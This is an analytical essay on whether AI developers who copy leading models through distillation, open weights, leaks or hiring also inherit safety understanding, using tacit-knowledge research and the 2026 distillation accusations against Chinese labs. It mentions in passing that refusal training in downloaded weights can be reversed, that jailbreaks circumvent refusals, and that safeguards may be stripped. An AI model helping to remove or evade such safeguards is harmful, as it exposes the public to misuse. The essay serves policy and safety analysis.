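# Do fast-following AI developers inherit the safety understanding of the originators?

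## What it would mean to inherit safety understanding

Fast-following AI developers are companies that match the abilities of the leading AI models some months later, partly by learning from the companies that built them. They read those companies' papers, hire their staff, train on their models' answers, and sometimes obtain leaked recipes or files. This is cheaper and quicker than working everything out from scratch. Safety understanding means knowing how an AI system can fail, why each protection is there, and when that protection stops working. A company could in principle learn to build the system without learning any of this, and people disagree about how often that happens.

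*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, states the pessimistic view bluntly. In the post, published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly training on Claude's answers, through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic wrote that models built that way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American developers put in place against uses such as developing biological weapons.

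Anthropic gave no test results for that claim. Its evidence (accounts, request metadata, timing) concerns the copying, not what the copying left out, and it did not report testing any DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax model with harmful requests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. The three laboratories compete with it, and in the same post it used the accusation to argue for export controls on advanced chips. In October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated mission of responsible AI development, so money is one of its motives but not the only one. None of this makes the claim false, but it is a reason to want independent tests.

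Two other bodies made similar claims, and neither adds much evidence. On the same day as Anthropic's post, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped to found, published its *Issue Brief* (2026). The brief warns that a distilled model may program very well and yet have picked up "little, if any, of the safety training" that the original model received. It offers no test results either. Then in April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that these campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", as reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic's wording fits protections that are lost in copying, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas Kratsios described someone removing them on purpose, and a developer that does so presumably knows they were there.

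The opposite hypothesis is that followers end up safer than originators. An originator learns about many failures by experiencing them. A user finds a request that gets past the filters, and the developer has to work out why, spend time and money on a fix, and absorb the damage to its reputation. A follower can read about the episode and design around it from the start. It can also see which protections held up after release and which annoyed customers without stopping misuse. This works only if the originator discloses the failure, and the follower learns of it before its own release and understands the cause as well as the patch. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between protections.

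### Who copies what

An originator is a developer that reaches a capability first, through its own research. A fast follower reaches the same capability months later, partly by learning from the originator. The same firm can be an originator for some capabilities and a fast follower for others.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. As Anthropic acknowledges, laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this authorised distillation from the adversarial kind, in which the copier typically breaks the teacher's terms of use. A company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. A covert copier sees only the finished text of the teacher's replies to the copier's questions.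 By Anthropic's account, the three laboratories asked mostly about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Models seldom refuse ordinary requests on these subjects, so the transcripts would contain few refusals for the student to imitate. This is a plausible mechanism for the pessimistic view, but it does not prove that view correct.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which also includes the training data and code needed to replicate the model. Almost no prominent developer releases all of these, so people who download their models get the weights without the procedure that produced them. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases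 and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI.

Open-weight developers and followers only partly overlap. OpenAI, usually considered an originator, released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and a follower can keep its weights private. But many of the best-known followers publish theirs, which is why most of the available measurements concern open-weight models.

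Model-level safeguards are protective behaviour trained into the model itself, such as refusing harmful requests. System-level safeguards surround the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, staff and software that monitor accounts for misuse, and the power to ban users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains why the difference matters once weights are public. Filters, monitoring and bans depend on control over access, so nobody can impose them on every downloaded copy. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily.

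Anthropic's phrase "those safeguards" does not distinguish between system-level and model-level safeguards. For system-level safeguards, the claim is true almost by definition. A follower cannot get a team that reviews suspicious accounts by collecting Claude's answers, however many it collects, so it has to build one if it wants one. For model-level safeguards, the claim may be true or false, and only experiments can show which.

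### Four layers

Safeguards are still only part of what a follower might inherit. It helps to divide the whole into four layers:

- **Safe behaviour in the product.** The model declines to help with a nerve agent.
- **Written procedures.** The developer has a test protocol, a list of requests the model must refuse, a rule for when to hold back a release.
- **Know-why.** People at the developer know the reason for each step, as opposed to the step itself: which failure led to this test, which attacks that filter stops and which it does not.
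- **An organisation able and willing to act.** Those people have the skill, the budget and the authority to use what they know, including when it delays a launch.

A cook can have one layer of safety understanding without the others. A chilli recipe calls for boiling dried kidney beans hard for ten minutes before turning down the heat. The hard boil destroys a toxin in raw beans that may survive a gentle simmer. A cook who has only the written procedure can follow it exactly and serve a safe dish without ever having heard of the toxin, but may go wrong when something changes. The cook might buy a slow cooker, see that the beans soften after eight hours anyway, and skip the boil as unnecessary. Or the cook might switch to tinned beans, which are already cooked, and keep boiling them until they are mushy. A cook with the know-why would understand that the boil is vital with the slow cooker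 and pointless with tinned beans. The organisation matters too, because even a cook who knows about the toxin may be under pressure from an owner who wants lunch served by noon.

A developer that has learned only from a teacher model's outputs is in roughly the position of someone who has only tasted the chilli. They are worse off than the cook with the recipe, because they may get the seasoning right without knowing that the chilli was boiled.

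AI developers often use a method in conditions it was not written for. For example, a developer may follow a published method to train its model to refuse dangerous questions in conversation, then connect the model to a web browser and a command line so that it can carry out long tasks unattended. The published description may not cover whether the refusal training still works when the harmful step is the fortieth in a chain of innocent-looking ones. To answer that, somebody has to know what the training relied on, or know enough to find out.

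Each layer needs its own kind of evidence. An outsider can check safe behaviour by sending the model requests, and can check procedures by reading them if the developer publishes them. Know-why is visible mainly when a developer meets a situation its procedures did not cover, and willingness when safety requires giving something up. A copied model's behaviour is weak evidence about know-why either way. Borrowed good behaviour can last as long as conditions stay the same, and a developer whose model behaves badly may have understood the protection but been unwilling to make the sacrifices it required. The developer may also just be new to the field, since any new entrant, including one that copied nothing, starts with a small safety staff and little experience of its own products in use. Even an organisation's ability to learn from others, which management researchers call absorptive capacity,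 depends on what it already knows.

The pessimists and the optimists are partly making claims about different things. Anthropic's claim is about behaviour and the protections around it, while the hope that followers learn from other developers' accidents is about know-why. A follower could release a model with weak refusals and still understand exactly how the originator's system failed. It is just as possible for a follower to release a well-behaved model when no one on its staff can explain why it behaves well, and this is harder to detect from outside.

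### How far behind followers are

Followers have little time to learn. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, one of the three laboratories Anthropic had accused. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

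Other measures of general ability give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running collection of estimates, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap also depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. One would expect that pattern if followers catch up partly by getting better at well-known tests, in which case the three-month figure understates their lag.

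In cybersecurity, where the danger of misuse is most immediate, the gap is about twice as long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model and estimates that it trails the closed frontier by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though they caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In July, UK AISI used its own tests to estimate a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. Its December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the gap has broadly held.

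All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones as a proxy for comparing followers with originators. They also measure from public release. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the figures may understate how much time an originator had with a capability.

A short gap matters because some failures come to light only after many people have used a system for a while. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. For Moonshot to learn from Fable's weaknesses in that time, users had to encounter them, Anthropic had to diagnose them and choose to publish its findings, and Moonshot had to read those findings and act on them. Any lesson that required retraining had to arrive even sooner. The deadline is final because, as UK AISI points out, a developer that releases weights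 permanently loses the ability to repair its safeguards or withdraw the model, both of which a closed developer can still do.

Outsiders also benefit from the same interval, which UK AISI calls "preparation time". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how trusted defenders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone.

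Still, a short gap does not prove that a developer's understanding is shallow. A developer that stays within two or three months of the frontier probably employs people who know a great deal about these systems, and some of that knowledge should help with safety. A developer two years behind would have far more published experience to draw on, but perhaps fewer people who could understand it.

Judging whether a particular follower has inherited an originator's safety understanding takes several steps, and the order matters. The first is to find out how much of that understanding is written down and how much only the originator's staff know. The second is to establish how the follower got its capability, because a newly hired engineer brings things that a collection of transcripts does not. The third is to look at comparison cases. States and companies have been copying weapons, aircraft and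 medicines for decades, long enough for the consequences to show. This background makes it easier to interpret tests of the follower's models, which are the fourth step. The fifth is to examine the developer, which may not have known what was needed, may not have cared, or may just have been new. Choosing a remedy comes last because it depends on the explanation. Publishing a safety method helps a developer that lacked it, but not one that had it and left it out.

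## Which knowledge is lost in copying

A rival could obtain every document a developer has and still lack the knowledge that is in the skills and habits of its staff. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. Most cyclists cannot state the rule that keeps them upright, which relates the curve of their path to their speed and the angle of their lean. Learning the rule from a physics book would not teach anyone to ride.

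Tacit knowledge includes things people could write down but have not, and things no description would convey. A follower that copies from text misses both kinds, and publishing more could supply only the first.

### Building a laser from written instructions

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, announced the device in early 1970, about two years after first getting it to work. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at five in North America.

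Journals had published a good deal about the laser by the time Collins wrote. Several people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, often more than once, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and they gave up after failing to find out why.

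Tacit knowledge explains only part of this. The laboratories were also competing, and some scientists withheld information. One told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In other cases the source laboratory did not know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make them, and Collins estimates that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Two other laboratories built working lasers without that precision. One filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and the other, in America, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

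AI followers can run into any of these obstacles. An originator may keep quiet about how its misuse filters work, since the details would help people evade them, but it can still share them with someone it trusts. If the originator does not know which of its training steps makes the model refuse a dangerous request, it has no explanation to share, and somebody has to run experiments to find out.

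Distillation does not fit this picture neatly. Training on a teacher model's answers is more like watching a craftsman at work than reading a manual, so the student model might pick up habits that nobody ever wrote down. But those habits would be in the student's weights, and the follower's staff would learn nothing from the transfer.

Collins thought that a new field with visible apparatus was probably unusually good for illustrating his argument, and he allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi have also applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a much longer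 delay than in the laser case. Russian scientists had measured how well sapphire sustains a vibration some twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the result, in 1999. Collins attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge.

Rivalry and distance could explain much of the trouble in these cases, so transfers within a single company are a useful comparison. Gabriel Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) examined 122 transfers of successful practices between units of the same company, across eight companies. It found three main barriers: the receiving unit lacked the background to take the practice in, neither side knew exactly which features made it work, or the two had a difficult working relationship. These mattered more than the conventional explanation, that units guard what they know or resist other people's ideas. The study may understate motivation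 because it relied on questionnaires, and people may be slower to report their own unwillingness than a technical difficulty. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a follower with poor safeguards did not want good ones.

### How much a follower can absorb

Szulanski's idea that the recipient's background matters comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. Their 1990 paper, *Absorptive Capacity*, points out that students who have learned one programming language learn a second more easily, and that firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. So research produces both new findings and the ability to understand findings made elsewhere.

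In simplified notation, the model they published in 1989, in *Innovation and Learning*, is:

z = M + g(θS + T)

Here z is the firm's usable knowledge and M is what it gets from its own research. S is its rivals' research, θ (theta) is the share of that research that leaks out, and T is relevant knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. Absorptive capacity, g, is the fraction of the leaked research and outside knowledge that the firm can use, and it rises with M. Because g multiplies everything in the brackets, a firm with a g near zero gains almost nothing from others, however much they publish.

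Cohen and Levinthal had commercial technology in mind, but one can apply the equation to capability and safety separately. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that the originators have done 100 units of research in each field, that half of it leaks, and that nothing comes from outside the industry. Suppose also that the follower does a lot of research on capability and little on safety.

| Case | M | g | θ | Usable knowledge (z) |
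|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 60 |
| Safety | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 8 |
| Safety, if originators publish everything | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 13 |
| Safety, if the follower absorbs more | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 + 0.6 × 50 = 33 |

Full publication adds only 5 units, because the follower can use only a tenth of what it reads. Raising g to 0.6 adds 25.

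These results depend heavily on the starting value of g. If it were above 0.3, publishing the other half of the research would help more than raising g to 0.6. The value used, 0.1, may well be too low for a developer that is good at capability research, since people who know how to train a model can probably follow a paper on training it to refuse. The last row also assumes that a developer could get from 0.1 to 0.6 while still doing only 3 units of safety work. This is hardly possible in the model, because g rises with a firm's own research. The developer would have to do more research or acquire expertise another way.

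Other assumptions matter too. Originators may publish safety work more freely than training recipes. If so, θ is already higher for safety, and there is less left to release. Setting T at zero leaves out public research by universities and government bodies such as UK AISI, although with g at 0.1, even 50 units of it would add only 5. S may not stay at 100 either. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, models two competing firms and finds that both do less research when learning from a rival is easy enough and the market is large enough.

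A more basic objection is that the equation treats knowledge as interchangeable units. Langlois and Robertson (1996) argue in *Spilt Knowledge* that the usual theory of knowledge spillovers rests on a "thin and misleading account" of productive knowledge. Collins's cases support this criticism, since a laboratory could get 99 of a laser's hundred details right and still have a laser that did not work. Missing details may matter even more for safety, because an attacker needs only one gap.

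Cohen and Levinthal assumed that the harder outside knowledge is to absorb, the more a firm's own research adds to its ability to absorb it. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, also find fault with their account, pointing out that this assumption fails at the extreme. If a piece of knowledge is impossible to absorb from outside, as some safety knowledge could be, no amount of preparation will help, and the firm can only work it out again for itself.

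The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. Cohen and Levinthal used data from the 1970s on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing. They could not observe absorptive capacity, so they looked at research spending. If firms do research partly to learn from others, then useful outside knowledge should prompt more spending where it is harder to learn. They found that research spending increased more with the relevance of basic science, which is harder to learn from because it is rarely tailored to a firm's needs, than with the relevance of applied science. This supports the theory's account of how firms invest, but the study did not measure what firms understood.

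### Missing protections are harder to notice

A follower with low absorptive capacity in safety may not try to raise it. Cohen and Levinthal describe a trap called "lockout", in which a firm that has not invested in a fast-moving field fails to recognise the signs that it should. They add that firms with modest absorptive capacity tend to look for new knowledge only after they have failed at something they measure, such as profit or market share. Aghion and Jaravel make a similar point about countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. Where absorptive capacity is low enough, a larger supply of outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build it.

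AI developers measure capability constantly, so a follower that lacks a useful technique finds out on the next benchmark. A missing protection may show only in a rare accident, or in misuse that the user hides. Suppose, again for illustration, that a follower's model scores ten percentage points below its rival's on a test of 500 coding problems. That is fifty more wrong answers, which the developer will notice. Now suppose that the same model lacks a protection and so does something dangerous once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If the public then holds a million conversations a day with the model, it will happen about ten times a day, but someone still has to recognise and report it. When the weights are public, many of those conversations happen on other people's computers, where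 the developer cannot see them.

The laser builders could tell when their copy was faulty because it produced no beam, and they could then telephone the source again. But the owner of a copied smoke alarm with a dead sensor has no reason to telephone anyone, because the alarm is as quiet as a working one until there is a fire.

Developers can get feedback on some safety protections almost as quickly as on coding. They can benchmark some protections, for example by counting how often a model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests. Users also tend to post jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's refusals) soon after a release. Feedback is much slower for failures that the developer has not thought to test for.

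### How followers can recover what is lost

Tacit knowledge can eventually be written down. The early articles on the laser were mostly claims of priority. By the time Collins published his study, four years after the announcement, one journal article gave scale drawings, machining instructions and even manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, its staff first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. The article had taken years to appear and still left people with questions. AI followers work to much shorter deadlines, and many of them will release a model before anyone has written the equivalent article.

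Hiring is a quicker way to acquire such knowledge. Of the twelve transfers of information that Collins traced, four involved people moving between laboratories for an extended period. Cohen and Levinthal accept that firms can buy some expertise this way but think the effect is limited, because new technical staff take considerable time to integrate and much of what makes them effective is specific to the firm they have joined. Hiring may also fail to transfer knowledge that individuals do not hold on their own. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's view that an important form of tacit knowledge is collective and that individuals draw on it as members of a group. A safety engineer who changes employers can still recognize suspicious test results, but she no longer works with the colleague who remembers every past incident or the manager who had the authority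 to hold back a release.

Followers can also rediscover things. A British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after Origin, although the simpler version had apparently not occurred to them. Today's AI followers lag by about the same amount, which suggests that a developer doing serious research of its own might rediscover protections as well. But both laboratories knew they wanted a more powerful laser, whereas a developer is unlikely to look for a defence against a failure it has never heard of.

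The last reply is that originators may not have much know-why to pass on. One scientist who described the development of the advanced laser told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked, which contradicted each other. An AI developer can easily be in the same position. It may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, put a filter in front of it and monitor accounts, then see little misuse without knowing which of the three is responsible. A follower can't lose this knowledge in copying if the originator never had it. The follower might even come to understand more than the originator. The laboratory with the banister rail showed that the electrodes did not need precise machining, which the source laboratory apparently did not know. But it could learn this from a shortcut only because it could see at once that the laser worked. A developer that drops a filter and sees no accidents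 for three months has learned much less.

### More tacit, or less sought?

If a follower does end up knowing much less about safety than about capability, this may be partly because safety knowledge is more tacit. Developers often add a protection after an incident, and because the protection keeps the incident from happening again, a person who studies the finished product will find no trace of it. Experienced testers may also sense that a model's answers are odd before they can say what is wrong with them.

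But capability work also depends on unwritten know-how. Leading developers do not publish many of the choices they make about data and settings when training large models, yet followers have come within months of the frontier. If followers can acquire that know-how when they want it, the fact that safety know-how is also unwritten is, on its own, a poor explanation for a much larger shortfall in safety. Followers may look less hard for safety knowledge, and commercial rivalry gives them reasons to. Or they may look just as hard but be unable to tell when they have found it. A developer working on capability can try twenty variations of a method and keep the one with the best score. This trial and error can make up for much missing know-how, but only if the score reflects what the developer cares about.

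One could tell these explanations apart by watching a follower that starts to take safety seriously. If it had only been neglecting safety, it should catch up about as fast as it did in capability, using published work and ordinary hires. If the knowledge is unusually tacit, the follower should keep failing until its staff have worked alongside people who have the skill, as the laser builders did. If poor feedback is the obstacle, better tests should help a lot even if nobody changes jobs.

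Followers have caught up quickly in capability, so when they lack a protection that is already well described in print, neglect and poor feedback are more likely explanations than tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge better explains gaps in judgement about new kinds of failure, when a model does something that no published test covers and somebody has to decide whether it matters.

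## Finding out how a follower got its capability

How a follower acquired a capability limits what it can have learned about safety in the process. Suppose two followers release equally capable models with matching benchmark scores. One hired several of the originator's safety engineers, while the other collected three million answers from the originator's model. The first has staff who might recognise a new kind of failure, but the second has only the text of those answers.

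A follower can get its capability by six main routes, and may use several at once. The table shows the most that each route could transfer for each layer.

| Route | Safe behaviour | Written procedures | Know-why | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | None until the follower trains it in | Whatever the originator published | Some, if the paper explains what failed | None |
| Open weights adapted by others | Trained refusals, unless the adapting weakens them | Only what the documentation contains | Little, though researchers can experiment on the weights | None |
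| Distillation through paid access | Whatever shows in the answers collected | Few | Little | None |
| Leaked code or training recipes | None until the follower uses them | Those that leaked | Some, in comments and notes | None |
| Stolen weights | Trained refusals, without the surrounding filters | None | Little, though researchers can experiment on the weights | None |
| Hired staff | None until they build it | Those they remember | A good deal, in their own specialism | Skill and judgement, but no budget or authority |

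The last column is nearly empty because followers can't copy a manager's willingness to delay a launch from a document or file, so they have to supply it themselves.

Reading papers is the most ordinary way for a follower to get a capability. Epoch AI discusses replicating other laboratories' innovations as one way for developers with less computing power to keep up. But a paper usually describes the version of a method that worked and often omits the failed versions, which would be the most useful for understanding why the final one looks as it does.

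Open weights let a follower start from a finished model, and American companies do this too. In March 2026 the US company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) recounts that developers found the label "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the service's responses, and that a co-founder then admitted the company had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A colleague said that only about a quarter of the computing had gone into the base model and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Anysphere therefore started with whatever refusals Moonshot had trained into the model, and only testing could show how many remain after the additional training.

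Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in a similar position. The trained refusals would still work, but the thief would have to steal the filters separately and then choose to run them. Leaked code varies more. A leaked training recipe might include an engineer's note about the incident that led to a step, or it might only list settings.

Staff carry the most know-why, and sometimes documents as well. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawful movement from American to Chinese laboratories may be modest, since Epoch AI finds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Some do return, including Moonshot's founder, Yang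 Zhilin, who earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh, according to Fortune (2026). A doctorate helps someone understand other people's research, which raises a firm's absorptive capacity, but it does not teach them what went wrong inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the accused firms asked for

Distillation is the route with the most public evidence, though nearly all of it comes from the accusers. By Anthropic's count, the three laboratories it accused in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for their 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, which targeted coding by agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) and using and coordinating software tools. Moonshot was responsible for more than 3.4 million, which targeted agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer.

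DeepSeek's share was far smaller, a little over 150,000 exchanges, but its requests were more varied. Besides asking for reasoning, it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as the reward in training DeepSeek's own model. It also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders.

In a June letter to US senators, which Reuters saw, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on distillation. They called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it.

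For most of the firms, the agencies list the skills that the firm sought. DeepSeek's list includes legal work, creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities". Moonshot's covers software engineering, mathematics and two general methods of training, and Alibaba's includes customer-service dialogue and creating images and characters. MiniMax sought reasoning and software engineering, and StepFun sought coding and agentic functions.

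Refusing dangerous requests is not on any of these lists, nor on Anthropic's. This fits Anthropic's claim that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards, but it is weak support because companies and agencies complaining of theft tend to describe the commercially valuable things that were taken. A copier can also pick up behaviour it never set out to collect. Thousands of customer-service conversations would probably include some in which the teacher declines an awkward request, though experiments are needed to find out whether the student learns from them. Claude's marks could have conveyed more about safety than its conversations. If a marking scheme asked whether an answer was harmful, the marks would pass on some of Claude's judgement about harm, but Anthropic does not report what the schemes covered. A firm may also have written its own safety examples or taken them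 from public datasets.

If Anthropic has interpreted the censorship requests correctly, DeepSeek was already putting effort into what its model should decline to discuss. A developer that can train a model to avoid discussing dissidents has at least some of the skills needed to do the same for nerve agents.

The follower's staff may still learn little. In the technical report for its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) lists as a design principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It argues that imitated intelligence is faster to acquire but gives developers less control over how the model behaves. In the Interconnects essay *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert relays a related conjecture from the investor Kevin Xu that companies that depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. If Xu is right about capability,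 the same should hold for safety, because a team that copies good answers never has to find out what produces bad ones. This applies only to the parts of the model that the firm copied.

### China's replies

China's commerce ministry first responded in July, after White House adviser Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the prevalence of distillation is not evidence that Chinese companies had not distilled American models.

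The ministry answered the September advisory in much the same way. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures. The article also quotes Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who accuses Washington of conflating commercial competition with national security to justify further sanctions.

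There is good evidence that American developers distil as well. Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Lambert has an interest in defending distillation, since the Olmo models he helped build at the research institute Ai2 are also distilled from a mixture of other models. But he thinks some of the Chinese laboratories got round access controls to extract reasoning that the American companies meant to keep hidden, and he calls this abuse.

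The Fudan essay's most important reply, for the question of safety understanding, is that the accused firms also invent things. It credits DeepSeek with multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about earlier text so that long documents take less memory, and with a form of sparse attention, which uses only selected parts of that text. DeepSeek could not have learned how to build either from Claude's answers. The essay also credits DeepSeek with mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, but that idea is decades older than the company.

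DeepSeek originated methods for making models efficient, whatever it copied in other areas, and it probably knows more than anyone about how those methods fail. Suppose a model with sparse attention misses a safety instruction given early in a long conversation. DeepSeek's engineers would be well placed to find out why, while an American company that had adopted the method from their paper would lack some of the knowledge needed to do so.

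### How investigators infer the route, and how they go wrong

Anthropic relied mainly on account records. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata (the technical details attached to each message), and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It observed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch that quickly, but seldom across thousands of coordinated accounts.

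Records of this kind can show who collected the answers, but much less about how they were used. The agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, so some of a firm's traffic may come from its engineers' ordinary work. The resellers that supply access mix different customers' requests together, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the exchange counts are the providers' own and have not been independently verified. It adds that benchmark results alone cannot separate a firm's own progress from gains due to distillation.

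Release dates are a simple check on claims of distillation, and they cast doubt on part of the agencies' advisory. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month (Fortune, 2025). Three of the listed models came out too late to have been used for the original R1 or V3. *The 18 Months That Rewrote AI* dates Claude 3.7 to 24 February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models, and the listed GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have been used. But the list is poor evidence of how DeepSeek first caught up. The list for Moonshot is also odd, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody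 needed a fraudulent account to learn from it.

Dates can also wrongly seem to rule out copying. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that the Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered Kratsios with a joke: Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks K3 is a copy of Fable from the ground up. But 1 July was when Fable returned after a restriction that eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates to 12 June, so it had been available before the restriction. A developer can also add a teacher model's answers in the last stage of training, which is much shorter than the full training process.

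The evidence on Moonshot has also changed over time. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled K3 (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In a post that day, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI dated the earliest activity it had seen to the first week of July. That would have been very late for K3, but early enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

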